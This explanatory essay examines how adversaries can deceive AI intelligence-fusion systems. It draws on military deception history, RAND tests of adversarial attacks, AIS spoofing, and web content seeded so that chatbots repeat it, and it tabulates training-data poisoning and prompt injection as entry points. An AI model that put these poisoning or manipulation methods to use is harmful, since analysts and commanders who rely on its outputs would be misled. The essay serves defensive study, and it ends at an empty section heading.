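# Deceiving AI intelligence systems, and how analysts test their conclusions

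## What does an AI fusion system do with intelligence reports?

Intelligence services gather information that officials cannot gather for themselves and work out what it means. *AI and expertise*, an essay on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, divides this job into sensing and sense-making. A service recruits agents, photographs missile sites from orbit and intercepts messages, then processes what it collects for policymakers and commanders. Fusion is the part of sense-making that combines reports from different kinds of sources into one account of a situation. An AI fusion system does much of this work with software that labels images, picks names out of documents, matches records and drafts text.

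Intelligence services turned to such software mainly because they collect more than people can look at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

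Using more data also means depending on more outsiders to produce it. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that these systems generally work better with more data, which pushes militaries to combine their own secret reporting with commercial and public material. A false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese merchant ship came from such a combination.

In an invented case, an analyst asks whether Norvane, a freight company, is carrying missile parts. The system holds three reports that suggest it is: a customs document, an online news item and an informant's account. It also holds two company records. One lists a director as "Anton Markov, born 1979" and the other lists "A. Markoff, born 1979".

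If the system wrongly answers yes, the cause could be deception, where an adversary planted one or more of the reports. It could also be machine error, such as software misreading an honest document, or stale data, such as a company record that was accurate until the director resigned. The analyst may see the same wrong answer in each case, but only deception involves an opponent who can watch what the service believes and adjust to it.

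### From collection to the knowledge graph

Collection turns an agent's conversation, a radio transmission or a web page into a report with some description of its origin. Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it, is usually most complete at this point, but it already has gaps. The officer who runs the Norvane informant may know whether the informant saw the cargo or heard about it from a cousin, but a service that protects its informants will circulate his account without his name and perhaps with only a vague line about his access. The customs document has a date and a stamp, though the description of the goods may come from whoever declared them. The news item may not say where its information came from.

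The system next detects objects in images and extracts information from text. In the Maven Smart System, a US military platform, computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around each, according to CSIS. Text software extracts names, dates, companies and the relationships between them from a document and stores them as separate fields. This tends to drop the original wording, so "I saw the crates" and "a man at the port thinks so" can both become the same entry, *Norvane – carries – missile parts*. With an image, other systems may receive the box and its label but not the original file, which shows the haze, the camera angle and the time of day.

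Detection and extraction software often attaches a model score, the number an AI system gives to its own output. Screens often display this score as "confidence", which is misleading. A high score on "Norvane" in the customs document relates only to whether the software picked out the right name, not to whether the shipper told the truth. A cleanly typed forgery may well score higher than a genuine form with a smudge across it. People can check the labels, and Maven's interface has a function for doing so. But an analyst who confirms that a yellow box surrounds a missile launcher has checked only the label, and the launcher may still be a decoy.

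The next step, entity resolution, determines which of the extracted names and descriptions refer to the same person, organisation, place or object. *A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (Papadakis, Skoutas and colleagues, 2019) explains that software cannot simply compare every record with every other, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. Ten times the records means about a hundred times the comparisons. Systems therefore use blocking, which restricts comparison to pairs that are likely to match, such as records with similar surnames, and filtering, which quickly picks out pairs likely to pass a set threshold of similarity. The software then determines whether each remaining pair matches by weighing points of agreement, such as a shared birth year, against points of disagreement, such as different spellings of a surname.

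Record matching can go wrong in two ways. A false merge combines records of different entities, so that two men born in 1979 become a single director. A false split treats records of one entity as belonging to two or more, so that one man's dealings are listed separately under "Markov" and "Markoff" and nobody sees them together. The uncertainty of a match is usually lost. If the merged profile keeps only one spelling and one number, a later user cannot tell that the match was a close call or which record contributed which detail. Blocking leaves even less to check, because the software produces no result for pairs it never compares.

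The resolved entities go into a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the links between them. Norvane becomes one node and its director another, with a link joining them. An analyst can ask which other companies the director is connected with and get an answer in seconds. But a link based on a rumour looks the same as one based on a court filing, unless the designers store each link's source and the interface displays it. If a link has no end date, a former director also appears to be a current one.

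The graph can also make a claim appear to have more independent sources than it does. Sources are independent if their errors have no common cause, such as a shared origin or a shared controller. The claim about Norvane has three reports behind it. If the journalist worked from the customs document, and the informant had read the journalist's report, the three reports amount to one, though a counter beside the link would still show "3".

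### From the graph to a drafted report

Hypothesis ranking takes the evidence in the graph and a list of rival explanations, then orders or scores the explanations by how well the evidence supports them. For Norvane, the list might contain missile parts, ordinary machine parts, and the deception hypothesis, which is that an adversary arranged the evidence to be seen. The software cannot rank an explanation that nobody puts on the list. Once it has reduced each report to "supports" or "does not support", the comparison also leaves out how the report reached the service, which is often the best clue to deception.

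This step is close to what human analysts regard as their own work. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, treats forming hypotheses and deciding between competing interpretations as central to that work. Public descriptions of deployed systems cover ranking options more than ranking explanations. According to CSIS, Maven has an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons available for a given strike, which assumes that the target has already been identified.

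The system's last step is to draft a report, usually by retrieval-augmented generation. A search component finds stored passages that resemble the analyst's question and copies them into the input of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model then produces text a fragment at a time, each fragment a likely continuation of everything in its input. This basic procedure does not check whether the passages are true. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), a paper on machine-written news digests, warns against treating retrieved evidence as automatically reliable.

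The model draws on what it learned in training as well as on the passages. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) points out that this stored knowledge can conflict with the retrieved documents, that the documents may themselves contain errors and contradictions, and that nobody can inspect how the model combines the two. A sentence about Norvane in the finished draft might rest on the informant, the news item or something the model learned about freight companies in general, and it will read equally fluently in each case.

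Disagreement between sources also tends to be lost. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) observe in *EvidentialRAG* that most retrieval systems treat the passages they retrieve as certain and consistent, when sources may disagree because one is out of date, mistaken or ambiguous, or because the matter itself is uncertain. An intelligence service must also allow for sources that lie deliberately. The design in *EvidentialRAG* carries unresolved conflict forward as uncertainty, so engineers can build systems that avoid this loss.

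### What the CIA and the Pentagon use

The CIA already uses summaries like these. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes the agency's OSIRIS tool, which applies language models to large volumes of public material and lets analysts ask a chatbot about the results. On 9 April 2026, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he said this happened the previous year, when the agency also had more than 300 AI projects.

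Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) called that report the first "written without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it fully autonomous. Neither article presents its description as a quotation from Ellis. None of the three accounts gives the report's subject, its sources or the review it went through, so it is unclear whether software also chose the evidence or only wrote up what people had chosen. The report also may not have been the first of its kind in American intelligence. In June 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, described products that already went out under the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said at an event covered by Breaking Defense that "no human hands"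 took part in the template or its dissemination.

Ellis's plans are better documented. Semafor reports that he expects AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He promised that they "won't do the thinking", but will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis. Key judgements are an assessment's main conclusions, so helping to draft them looks close to doing the thinking. He added that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes his director, John Ratcliffe, who has since explained the pace: "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach".

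The Maven Smart System is the largest fusion system that much is publicly known about. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video. Palantir builds the system, which now puts video, satellite images, radar, intercepts and documents on a single map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a journalist's count cited by CSIS. Users can pick a detected target, compare the weapons that can reach it, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

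Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) adds that his teams had connected new sources of intercepted signals and met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. By September Maven had over 100,000 users, twice the number in January, a senior official told a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Defence officials estimate that it takes in about 6 million pages of text a day, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

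Accounts of what the language model inside Maven did in the war come from the press. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the system, reported that Maven contained Claude, a model made by Anthropic, and was helping to select and prioritise targets in real time; The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* reprinted the story. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Post also reported that Maven and Claude had proposed hundreds of targets before the first attack, ranked them and supplied coordinates. The commander of the campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed in March only that his forces used "advanced AI tools" and that humans always make the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* noted that he did not name any system.

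The official figures measure speed and volume. They include a count of 13,000 targets struck, but not how many of those the system had labelled correctly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the results of early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

### Why an early error matters

Suppose Markov and Markoff are two men, but entity resolution has merged them. The graph now holds one director with both men's connections. The ranking step handles this input correctly and counts those connections as evidence about Norvane. The language model retrieves the result and writes a clear paragraph about the director and his associates. Only the merge was faulty, but the two spellings that might have prompted the analyst to question it are several processing steps back from the paragraph the analyst reads.

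Finished products can then go back into the system as inputs. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, an NGA official, described such a loop in June 2026, MeriTalk reported. Computer vision sorts the images, analysts add what they see, and the agency structures their observations and feeds them to its AI systems. Baker presented this as a way to improve later analysis, and it may well do so when the observations are right. Maven can likewise review damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application. If the Norvane assessment enters the store in the same way, the next analyst who searches for the company may find four reports instead of three, with the fourth based entirely on the others. Later steps treat earlier outputs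 as facts, and correcting one requires tracing it back through provenance that the processing tends to strip away.

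## How does deception of an intelligence service work?

Suppose that Norvane, the invented freight company, really is carrying missile parts, and the government behind the shipments wants a foreign intelligence service to miss them. The government can load the crates at night, leave them off the manifest and tell the crew nothing. Hiding the truth like this is called denial, and it leaves a gap in the service's records. The government can fill that gap through deception, which means showing the service something false. For example, it can issue paperwork for tractor gearboxes and let an informant see gearboxes on the quay.

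Most deceptions need some denial, meaning that the deceiver hides the truth, because a target who can see the truth will rarely believe a false story. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA, put secrecy at the centre of their definition of deception. They also count a lie as deception only if somebody believes it. A deceiver wants to shape the target's beliefs, influence the target's actions through them, and gain from those actions. Only the gain, they argue, is a proper measure of success. By that standard, a forged customs form that fools a fusion system has achieved little until an analyst or a commander acts on the result.

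### One wrong answer, or too many answers

A misleading deception makes one wrong answer so attractive that the target stops considering others. In 1941 Germany could not hide the armies it was massing on the Soviet border, so it passed them off as an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. German planners also encouraged a rumour that Hitler would send Stalin an ultimatum before any attack, and Stalin was waiting for one when Germany attacked.

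Other deceptions only make the target less certain, so that it delays or spreads its forces thinly. Before the landings in France in 1944, the Allies threatened invasions at points from Scandinavia to the eastern Mediterranean under a plan called Bodyguard. According to Daniel and colleagues, this helped to keep German troops in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them more in France. Russia's inflatable tanks and aircraft now have a similar effect in Ukraine. According to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), they force Ukrainian intelligence to spend effort checking each target and sometimes draw a precision missile.

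In *Stratagem*, a comparative study of more than a hundred battles and campaigns, Barton Whaley (1969) preferred the misleading kind. He wrote that the deceiver's ultimate goal is an enemy who is "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". His reasoning was partly arithmetic. An enemy who must guess among *n* equally plausible objectives guesses right with probability 1/*n*. Going from one objective to two raises his chance of being wrong from zero to 50 percent, but going from three to nine raises it only from 67 to 89 percent. Whaley considered the latter a marginal gain for at least three times the planning, messages and dummy installations.

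Some of this work has since become much easier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) points out that until recently a fabricator usually needed an intelligence service behind him to produce convincing false photographs or documents, and that generative AI now lets anyone make them. Adding doubt by sheer volume is probably more worthwhile than it was in 1969, at least against a service that relies on documents and images. The fabricators Mulligan describes are often just informants who want more money, so a false report from one of them need not be part of an adversary's plan.

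### What makes a deception succeed

*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) uses experimental psychology to explain why deceptions work so often. Its main conclusion is that reinforcing a belief is far easier than changing one, because people fit new information into the picture they already have and explain away what does not fit. For example, British intelligence once tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, hoping to make its other turned agents look more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides, however obvious he made it.

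Historical cases seem to support Heuer. He cites 68 of Whaley's cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of those in which commanders tried it, and in 79 percent of the cases the deceiver exploited something the victim already believed. The 91 percent figure probably overstates a deceiver's chances. Whaley explained in the 2007 reprint that his working rule was to look closely for deception wherever a source reported surprise, a method that tends to miss deceptions that surprised nobody.

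The second condition is control over several of the channels through which the target learns about the world. Heuer notes that people trust a small, consistent body of evidence more than a larger one with some contradictions. A deceiver who controls another channel can therefore add a confirming report and prevent a contradictory one. An Allied deception planner wrote in 1944 that an enemy reacts only when a second source confirms the first. The story also needs a good deal of truth, so that details the target checks turn out to be correct. One expert cited by Daniel and colleagues put the right proportion of truth at 80 to 90 percent.

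The third condition, which comes from Daniel and colleagues rather than Heuer, is feedback. A planted clue may work as intended, but it may also arrive garbled, or the target may misread it, dismiss it or never receive it. A deceiver who can watch the target's reactions knows which of these happened and can drop a failing story or extend a successful one. But a target that notices it is being watched can stage its reactions to mislead the original deceiver.

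### Operation Fortitude

In 1944 the Allies had all three. They planned to land in Normandy and wanted the German command to expect the main invasion further east, at the Pas de Calais, which the German generals already thought more likely. In 1943 the Allies had simulated preparations for a landing in France, but German intelligence ignored them because it judged the forces in Britain too weak. So for Fortitude, the 1944 deception, British planners invented an army. They had 35 to 40 divisions available for a Channel crossing, according to Daniel and colleagues, and built up an imaginary force of twice that number.

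The Germans could learn about this force in several ways. Dummy equipment suggested troop concentrations in south-east England, and false radio traffic imitated an army preparing to move. Allied bombing and planted rumours supported the same impression. Double agents reported what an observer on the ground would have seen. The best known was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named Garbo. Much of his reporting came from sub-agents whom he and his British handler had invented. A German analyst could compare two sub-agents' sightings, check both against an intercepted signal, and find that everything agreed. But these sources were not independent, because one group of planners controlled them all.

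Britain was an unusually good place to deceive German intelligence because it was an island, German air reconnaissance was in decline, and the British had turned the whole German spy network there. In the Mediterranean, where some genuine German agents kept reporting what they saw and heard, British deception was less precise and its results were harder to predict. German spymasters also earned more when their agents seemed to perform well, which gave them little reason to look for signs that those agents had been turned.

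The planners got feedback from ULTRA, the British decryption of German messages, which showed how Hitler and his staff were reacting. John Bevan, who directed British deception, gave ULTRA full credit for sustaining the more complicated stories. The planners had expected Fortitude to collapse soon after the landings on 6 June, once the Germans saw the size of the invasion. When the Germans kept waiting for a second invasion, the planners kept the story going for nearly two months, and powerful German forces stayed around Calais for six weeks.

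It is harder to say how much this contributed to the Allied victory. Roger Hesketh, who helped to run Fortitude and wrote its official account, recalled Aesop's fly, which sat on a chariot's axle and took credit for the dust. To measure Fortitude's effect, a historian would have to know what the Germans would have done without it. That is especially difficult for a deception that reinforces an existing belief, because the target might have kept the belief anyway. The Germans had also hedged somewhat by stationing troops along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

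### Why suspicion gives little protection

A more suspicious German staff might not have seen through all this. Heuer doubted that suspicion alone helps much, and the Norvane case shows why. Suppose the analyst expects gearboxes, because Norvane has always shipped machinery, and then receives a warning that some of the evidence may be false. Every report now looks less reliable, so the analyst depends more on prior expectation. The informant's true account of missile parts doesn't fit that expectation, so it looks the most likely to have been planted. When a deceiver has built on the target's beliefs, extra suspicion tends to make the target discard true evidence.

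Whaley found ten cases in which detailed attack plans fell into enemy hands. The enemy accepted all five forged sets and rejected four of the five genuine ones as forgeries. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the staffs were wrong in nine of them, and these errors do not suggest a simple lack of suspicion.

Suspicion can also lead analysts to see deception where there is none. Heuer argues that an enemy plot is a satisfying explanation because it explains accidents and confusion as deliberate, and nearly any evidence can fit it. An analyst who accepts that explanation too readily may therefore find that nothing can disprove it. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack, but the visit was genuine.

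Exposing a lie may not undo its effects. In one experiment that Heuer describes, psychologists asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones and told them, at random, that they were doing well or badly. The participants kept their impressions of their ability even after learning that the feedback was meaningless. Likewise, an officer who is told that an agent was under enemy control may doubt it, or may go on believing what the agent reported. Collecting more information does not reliably help, since it usually raises analysts' confidence more than their accuracy.

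Most of Heuer's evidence came from laboratory experiments, and he acknowledged that such findings are hard to apply to real intelligence work. He also thought that suspicion could be useful up to a point, especially for analysts who had never considered deception. He recommended comparing several explanations side by side and asking which evidence distinguishes between them. Later analysts turned this approach into checklists and exercises.

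### When the first reader is a machine

People are easy to deceive, so they are a low standard for judging AI systems. In late 2025, a NATO experiment gave experienced war planners accurate situation reports along with a fabricated news video. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* reports that the planners repeatedly set the accurate reports aside and ordered military action based on the video. The account comes from Reality Defender, which made the video and sells detection software, so it has an interest in an alarming result.

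In a 2020 opinion piece for The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Jacob Simpson argued that software could become easier to exploit than a human because its rules can stay the same long enough for an opponent to learn them. A warning system might treat a sudden rise in military transport flights as a sign of an attack, and a country that knew the threshold could keep its flights below it. Simpson thought the deceiver would need to know how its opponent had built the system, and he expected false training data to help only until the system adjusted to incoming data.

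A deceiver can fool a system that keeps learning by changing its behaviour so gradually that the system comes to treat the abnormal as normal. This method worked on people long before it could work on software. In February 1942, two German warships passed through the English Channel undetected after the Germans had gradually increased their jamming of British coastal radar until the operators were used to it. This example supports the view in the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability. On this view, the difference is in the consequences once commanders depend on the system.

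An intelligence service's preconceptions still affect its judgments when it uses AI. Simpson points out that no real data exist on wars that have not happened, so engineers must train AI systems partly on simulations, which reflect what their own side believes about the enemy. A deceiver who knows those beliefs can reinforce them, much as the British reinforced the German expectation that the Allies would land at Calais.

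The greatest change may be in scale. Deceivers always had to worry that no one would read a clue they planted. That is much less likely with a system that takes in millions of pages a day, so a minor detail may be worth planting even in a document that no analyst would ever have opened.

Scale also helps the defender, because software can go back over the entire record whenever something new arrives. Heuer describes how American analysts before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never examined the accumulated evidence as a whole. Software can also keep treating a report as 80 percent reliable, whereas people tend to either accept such a report fully or discard it. Whaley noticed that analysts who identified dummy tanks removed them from their maps without asking whether the dummies formed a pattern. A system that stored every known decoy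 could show where an enemy wanted to draw attention.

These advantages depend on reliable information about where each record came from. Without it, a system that compares a thousand records from one planner will treat them as independent, as the German analyst did with reports from Garbo's sub-agents, but much faster and on a larger scale.

### What the deceiver can see

There is good reason to doubt that machines will make deception much easier. The British could read German reactions in decrypted messages, but a government trying to deceive a fusion system would need to see merged profiles, rankings and drafts on classified networks to get similar feedback. Usually it will see only what the other government does. If that government does nothing, the deceiver cannot tell whether the system failed to match the false record to Norvane or ranked the false explanation first and an analyst rejected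 it, so it does not know what to fix.

The target also changes, because services update or replace their matching programs and keep adding data. A record that passes one program may fail the next version or a competitor's product, and the new data may contradict the story. Commercial models reduce this problem a little. If press reports that Maven contained Claude are right, an adversary could experiment with a related model that Anthropic sells to the public, though without Maven's data or settings. A deception may be more robust if, like Fortitude, it tells a story that would convince almost any reader who had only the sources the deceiver controlled, rather than being tuned to a particular model.

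Édouard Maurin (2026) argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that sensors now cover so much of the battlefield that hiding no longer protects moving troops. He says armies should therefore try to mislead the enemy's whole chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the commander at the end of it, and should coordinate their deceptions from small units up to the corps. He would judge the result by whether the enemy spends more on a decoy than the deceiver did, and by whether the deception gives the deceiver freedom of action.

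Maurin's best evidence concerns people. In January 2025 he was serving in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, when he made a fake radio call for help from a trench whose status was uncertain. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with an apparent prisoner to check the trench. The Ukrainian side learned from this that the Russians were listening and already held the position. ULTRA provided the same kind of feedback on a far larger scale. Maurin writes that the effect on automated classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result". He acknowledges that a decoy may work when a classifier first encounters its signature but fail after the classifier has trained on confirmed examples. He also discloses that he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys.

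The same caution applies to Mockingbird, a Ukrainian system that imitates the radio signals of radars, drones and command posts. Its maker, Clarum, argues that experienced Russian drone operators can recognise a physical decoy that emits no radio signals. This argument applies the old principle of confirmation across channels to decoys such as inflatable tanks. TechRadar's *Make them see what isn't there* reports that Clarum claims to have tested the system in combat but has published no independent measurements of how well it works.

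## Where can an adversary put false data in?

A government that wants to mislead a fusion system about Norvane can start with what it already owns, such as quays and ships. With more effort, it can publish web pages, plant papers in a registry, or place text in a language model's training data. The table lists six ways to insert false data, ordered roughly by how much access each one needs.

| Way in | What the adversary must control | Step affected first | How long the effect lasts |
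|---|---|---|---|
| Objects shown to sensors | The object and the ground around it | Detection | Until the object moves or engineers retrain the software |
| False position signals | A transmitter, or a feed to a tracking service | Collection | Hours on the live map, longer in stored tracks |
| Public web content | Websites and the means to fill them | Retrieval | While the pages or copies of them remain searchable |
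| Forged documents and invented identities | A channel that the service already uses | Extraction and entity resolution | Until somebody traces the record to its origin |
| Training data | Material that a developer collects before training | Every step that uses the model | Possibly the model's whole life, though further training can weaken it |
| Text read as an instruction | Wording that reaches the language model intact | Drafting | Each time the model reads the text |

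None of these involves breaking into the service's network. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out in a RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, that an intruder inside the network could change the data directly and also do far more damage.

### Objects in front of a sensor

An army can deceive an enemy's detection software without access to the enemy's computers. It can park an inflatable tank in a field, and the decoy works if the software labels it as a real tank. It can also hide a real object by making it look like something else.

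In the autumn of 2023, observers noticed car tyres on the wings of bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukraine had recently begun to use missiles with infrared cameras, some of which compare the camera's image with stored images of the target. A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse such missiles. But in the transcript of CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she gives a plane with tyres on its wings as the "classic unclassified example" of something that many computer-vision models fail to recognise. She doesn't name Russia or give anyone's motive in that passage.

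Confusing missiles is still a good explanation for the tyres. Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, which would make little sense as armour. But Business Insider notes that some observers took the tyres for shields, and SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* says Russia has never explained them. Nobody has published a measurement of how many missiles the tyres diverted, if any.

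Moore worried more about how long such a trick keeps working. If engineers need six months to teach a model about tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted the people who use the software to label new images and retrain the model themselves. Decoys also go out of date. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because algorithms would discount a decoy that did not also imitate a real aircraft's signature and routine.

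### RAND's test of attacks on military AI

An adversarial attack is a more technical method than using tyres. It uses the inner workings of a neural network to calculate a pattern that makes the network misread its input. Thousands of research papers have described such attacks or defences against them. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether an army could use such an attack in the field. In their scenario, one side uses cameras, radar and intercepted speech to look for a valuable object that the other side wants to keep hidden. Software sorts the material and people check whatever it finds.

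The first experiment tested how much an attacker has to know. A small network trained to sort tiny pictures into ten classes was 73 percent accurate. When the attacker had an exact copy of the network, accuracy on altered pictures fell to 8 percent. When the attacker knew neither the network's design nor its training data, and had to build a substitute, accuracy still fell to 18 percent. Keeping the model secret therefore gave little protection, at least for a simple network and an attacker who could change every pixel.

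The method worked much less well outdoors. The team attached printed patterns to a Jeep, drove it through rough country and filmed it from a drone. This time they assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detection models. Digital versions of the patterns had cut detection almost to zero, but the printed ones stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer capture them clearly. The researchers estimated that at realistic distances the patterns would have to be the size of football fields, which is too large for moving vehicles.

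They also calculated that if a pattern hid a vehicle in 99 percent of video frames, the software would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, since 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 detections a second. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, which favours the defender, because neighbouring frames look nearly the same and a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next.

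Simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a standard radar detection score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining brought the score back to 56, and the reflectors showed up as bright spots that would attract attention. Altered audio could make a transcription program turn "we plan on retreating" into "continue forward". A listener would not notice the change, but the effect did not survive transmission by radio. Simply degrading a recording hid the speaker's identity better than a calculated attack did. It reduced correct identification from 82 to 32 percent, while the calculated attack reduced it to 70 percent.

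Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic papers imply, because cheaper methods often work better. This conclusion doesn't rule out cheap physical deceptions, such as putting tyres on aircraft. The study left decoys for later work, so it gives little reassurance about deceptions that add a false object.

Its other recommendation was to combine different kinds of sensors, since a printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar. But sensors can also fail together. The study describes an Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three kinds of sensor failed to recognise her. This was machine error with no adversary involved, but a simple majority vote among the sensors would have given the wrong answer.

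### False position signals

Most large ships carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. The system exists to prevent collisions, and it depends on ships sending accurate data. Receivers on land and on satellites collect the signals, and companies sell the resulting tracks. A crew can broadcast a false position or another ship's identity. Someone without a ship can transmit false signals from the shore or send invented messages to a tracking website.

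In June 2021, public tracking sites showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate, HNLMS Evertsen, leaving Odesa and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. The false voyage was believable, since the real HMS Defender sailed close to Crimea within the week. It is not publicly known who created the tracks, or whether any intelligence system accepted them.

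A false signal of this kind enters during collection, and fusion then attaches it to a ship. If a freighter chartered by Norvane appears to be off Istanbul while it is loading missile parts elsewhere, the system may rule it out as the carrier. The false track leaves the live map when the transmissions stop, but it can stay in the archive for years. A model that learns normal shipping patterns from the archive will also learn from the false track.

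A wrong position can also have an innocent cause, such as a badly configured transmitter or the last signal from a ship that has since sailed out of range. Radar images can help by showing whether any ship was there, though they may not show which one.

### Public web content

Anyone can publish a web page, so the harder part is getting the system to retrieve it. Laboratory experiments since 2024 have shown that a few crafted passages, placed among millions of genuine ones, can determine a model's answer to a chosen question. Those experimenters could add text directly to the database, but a later test on live chatbots suggests that an adversary doesn't always need that access. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes a Chinese state television investigation in which researchers posted fake reviews across the web for the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that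 did not exist. Within hours chatbots were recommending it, and some were still doing so a day after the hoax became public.

The Apollo-9 was an easy case because no genuine page about it existed to contradict the fakes. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, is a better test because many of its claims have been publicly rebutted. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers.

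Two tests of how often chatbots repeat Russian disinformation produced very different results. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for the news-rating company NewsGuard, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims 33 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in another 48 percent of cases. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), an academic audit published seven months later, tested four chatbots using 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern. It found that 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

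Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard based its questions on 15 false stories that the network had spread, as Heise's *Poisoning training data* explains, so its 33 percent is a rate for questions about planted stories. Alyukov and colleagues used some of NewsGuard's questions but added others about the supposed presence of NATO forces in Ukraine and of American biological weapons laboratories near Russia, two claims that journalists and fact-checkers had written about for years. According to the researchers' account quoted by Pulse-Z, most references to Pravda sites were there to debunk the claim, and the references were concentrated in questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered, a gap the researchers call a data void.

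Coverage also changes over time. One of NewsGuard's questions was whether President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. In an informal test described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot both called the story false and linked to fact-checks. Perhaps those fact-checks had filled the gap in coverage by then.

The figures also depend on how answers are scored. A separate NewsGuard audit of another Russian network counted 181 of 570 answers, or 31.75 percent, as repeating a falsehood. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, 29 of those 181 answers came with a warning. If those 29 were not counted as repeating a falsehood, the rate would be 26.7 percent.

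Alyukov and colleagues blame information gaps more than manipulation. That finding is less reassuring for an intelligence analyst than for someone who asks a chatbot about a well-known claim, because an adversary can choose the subject and needs to influence only one answer. A question such as "Does Norvane carry missile parts?" is likely to fall into a data void, because few honest writers have any reason to discuss a small freight company. According to The Cipher Brief, the researchers accept that somebody could create a void on purpose. An intelligence service has secret reports that a public chatbot lacks, but it may not have many on Norvane.

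If the system only retrieves a page, deleting that page from its index should end the direct effect, but copies may survive. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia pages cited Pravda articles and that some chatbots used the network's material without mentioning its links to Russia.

### Forged documents and invented identities

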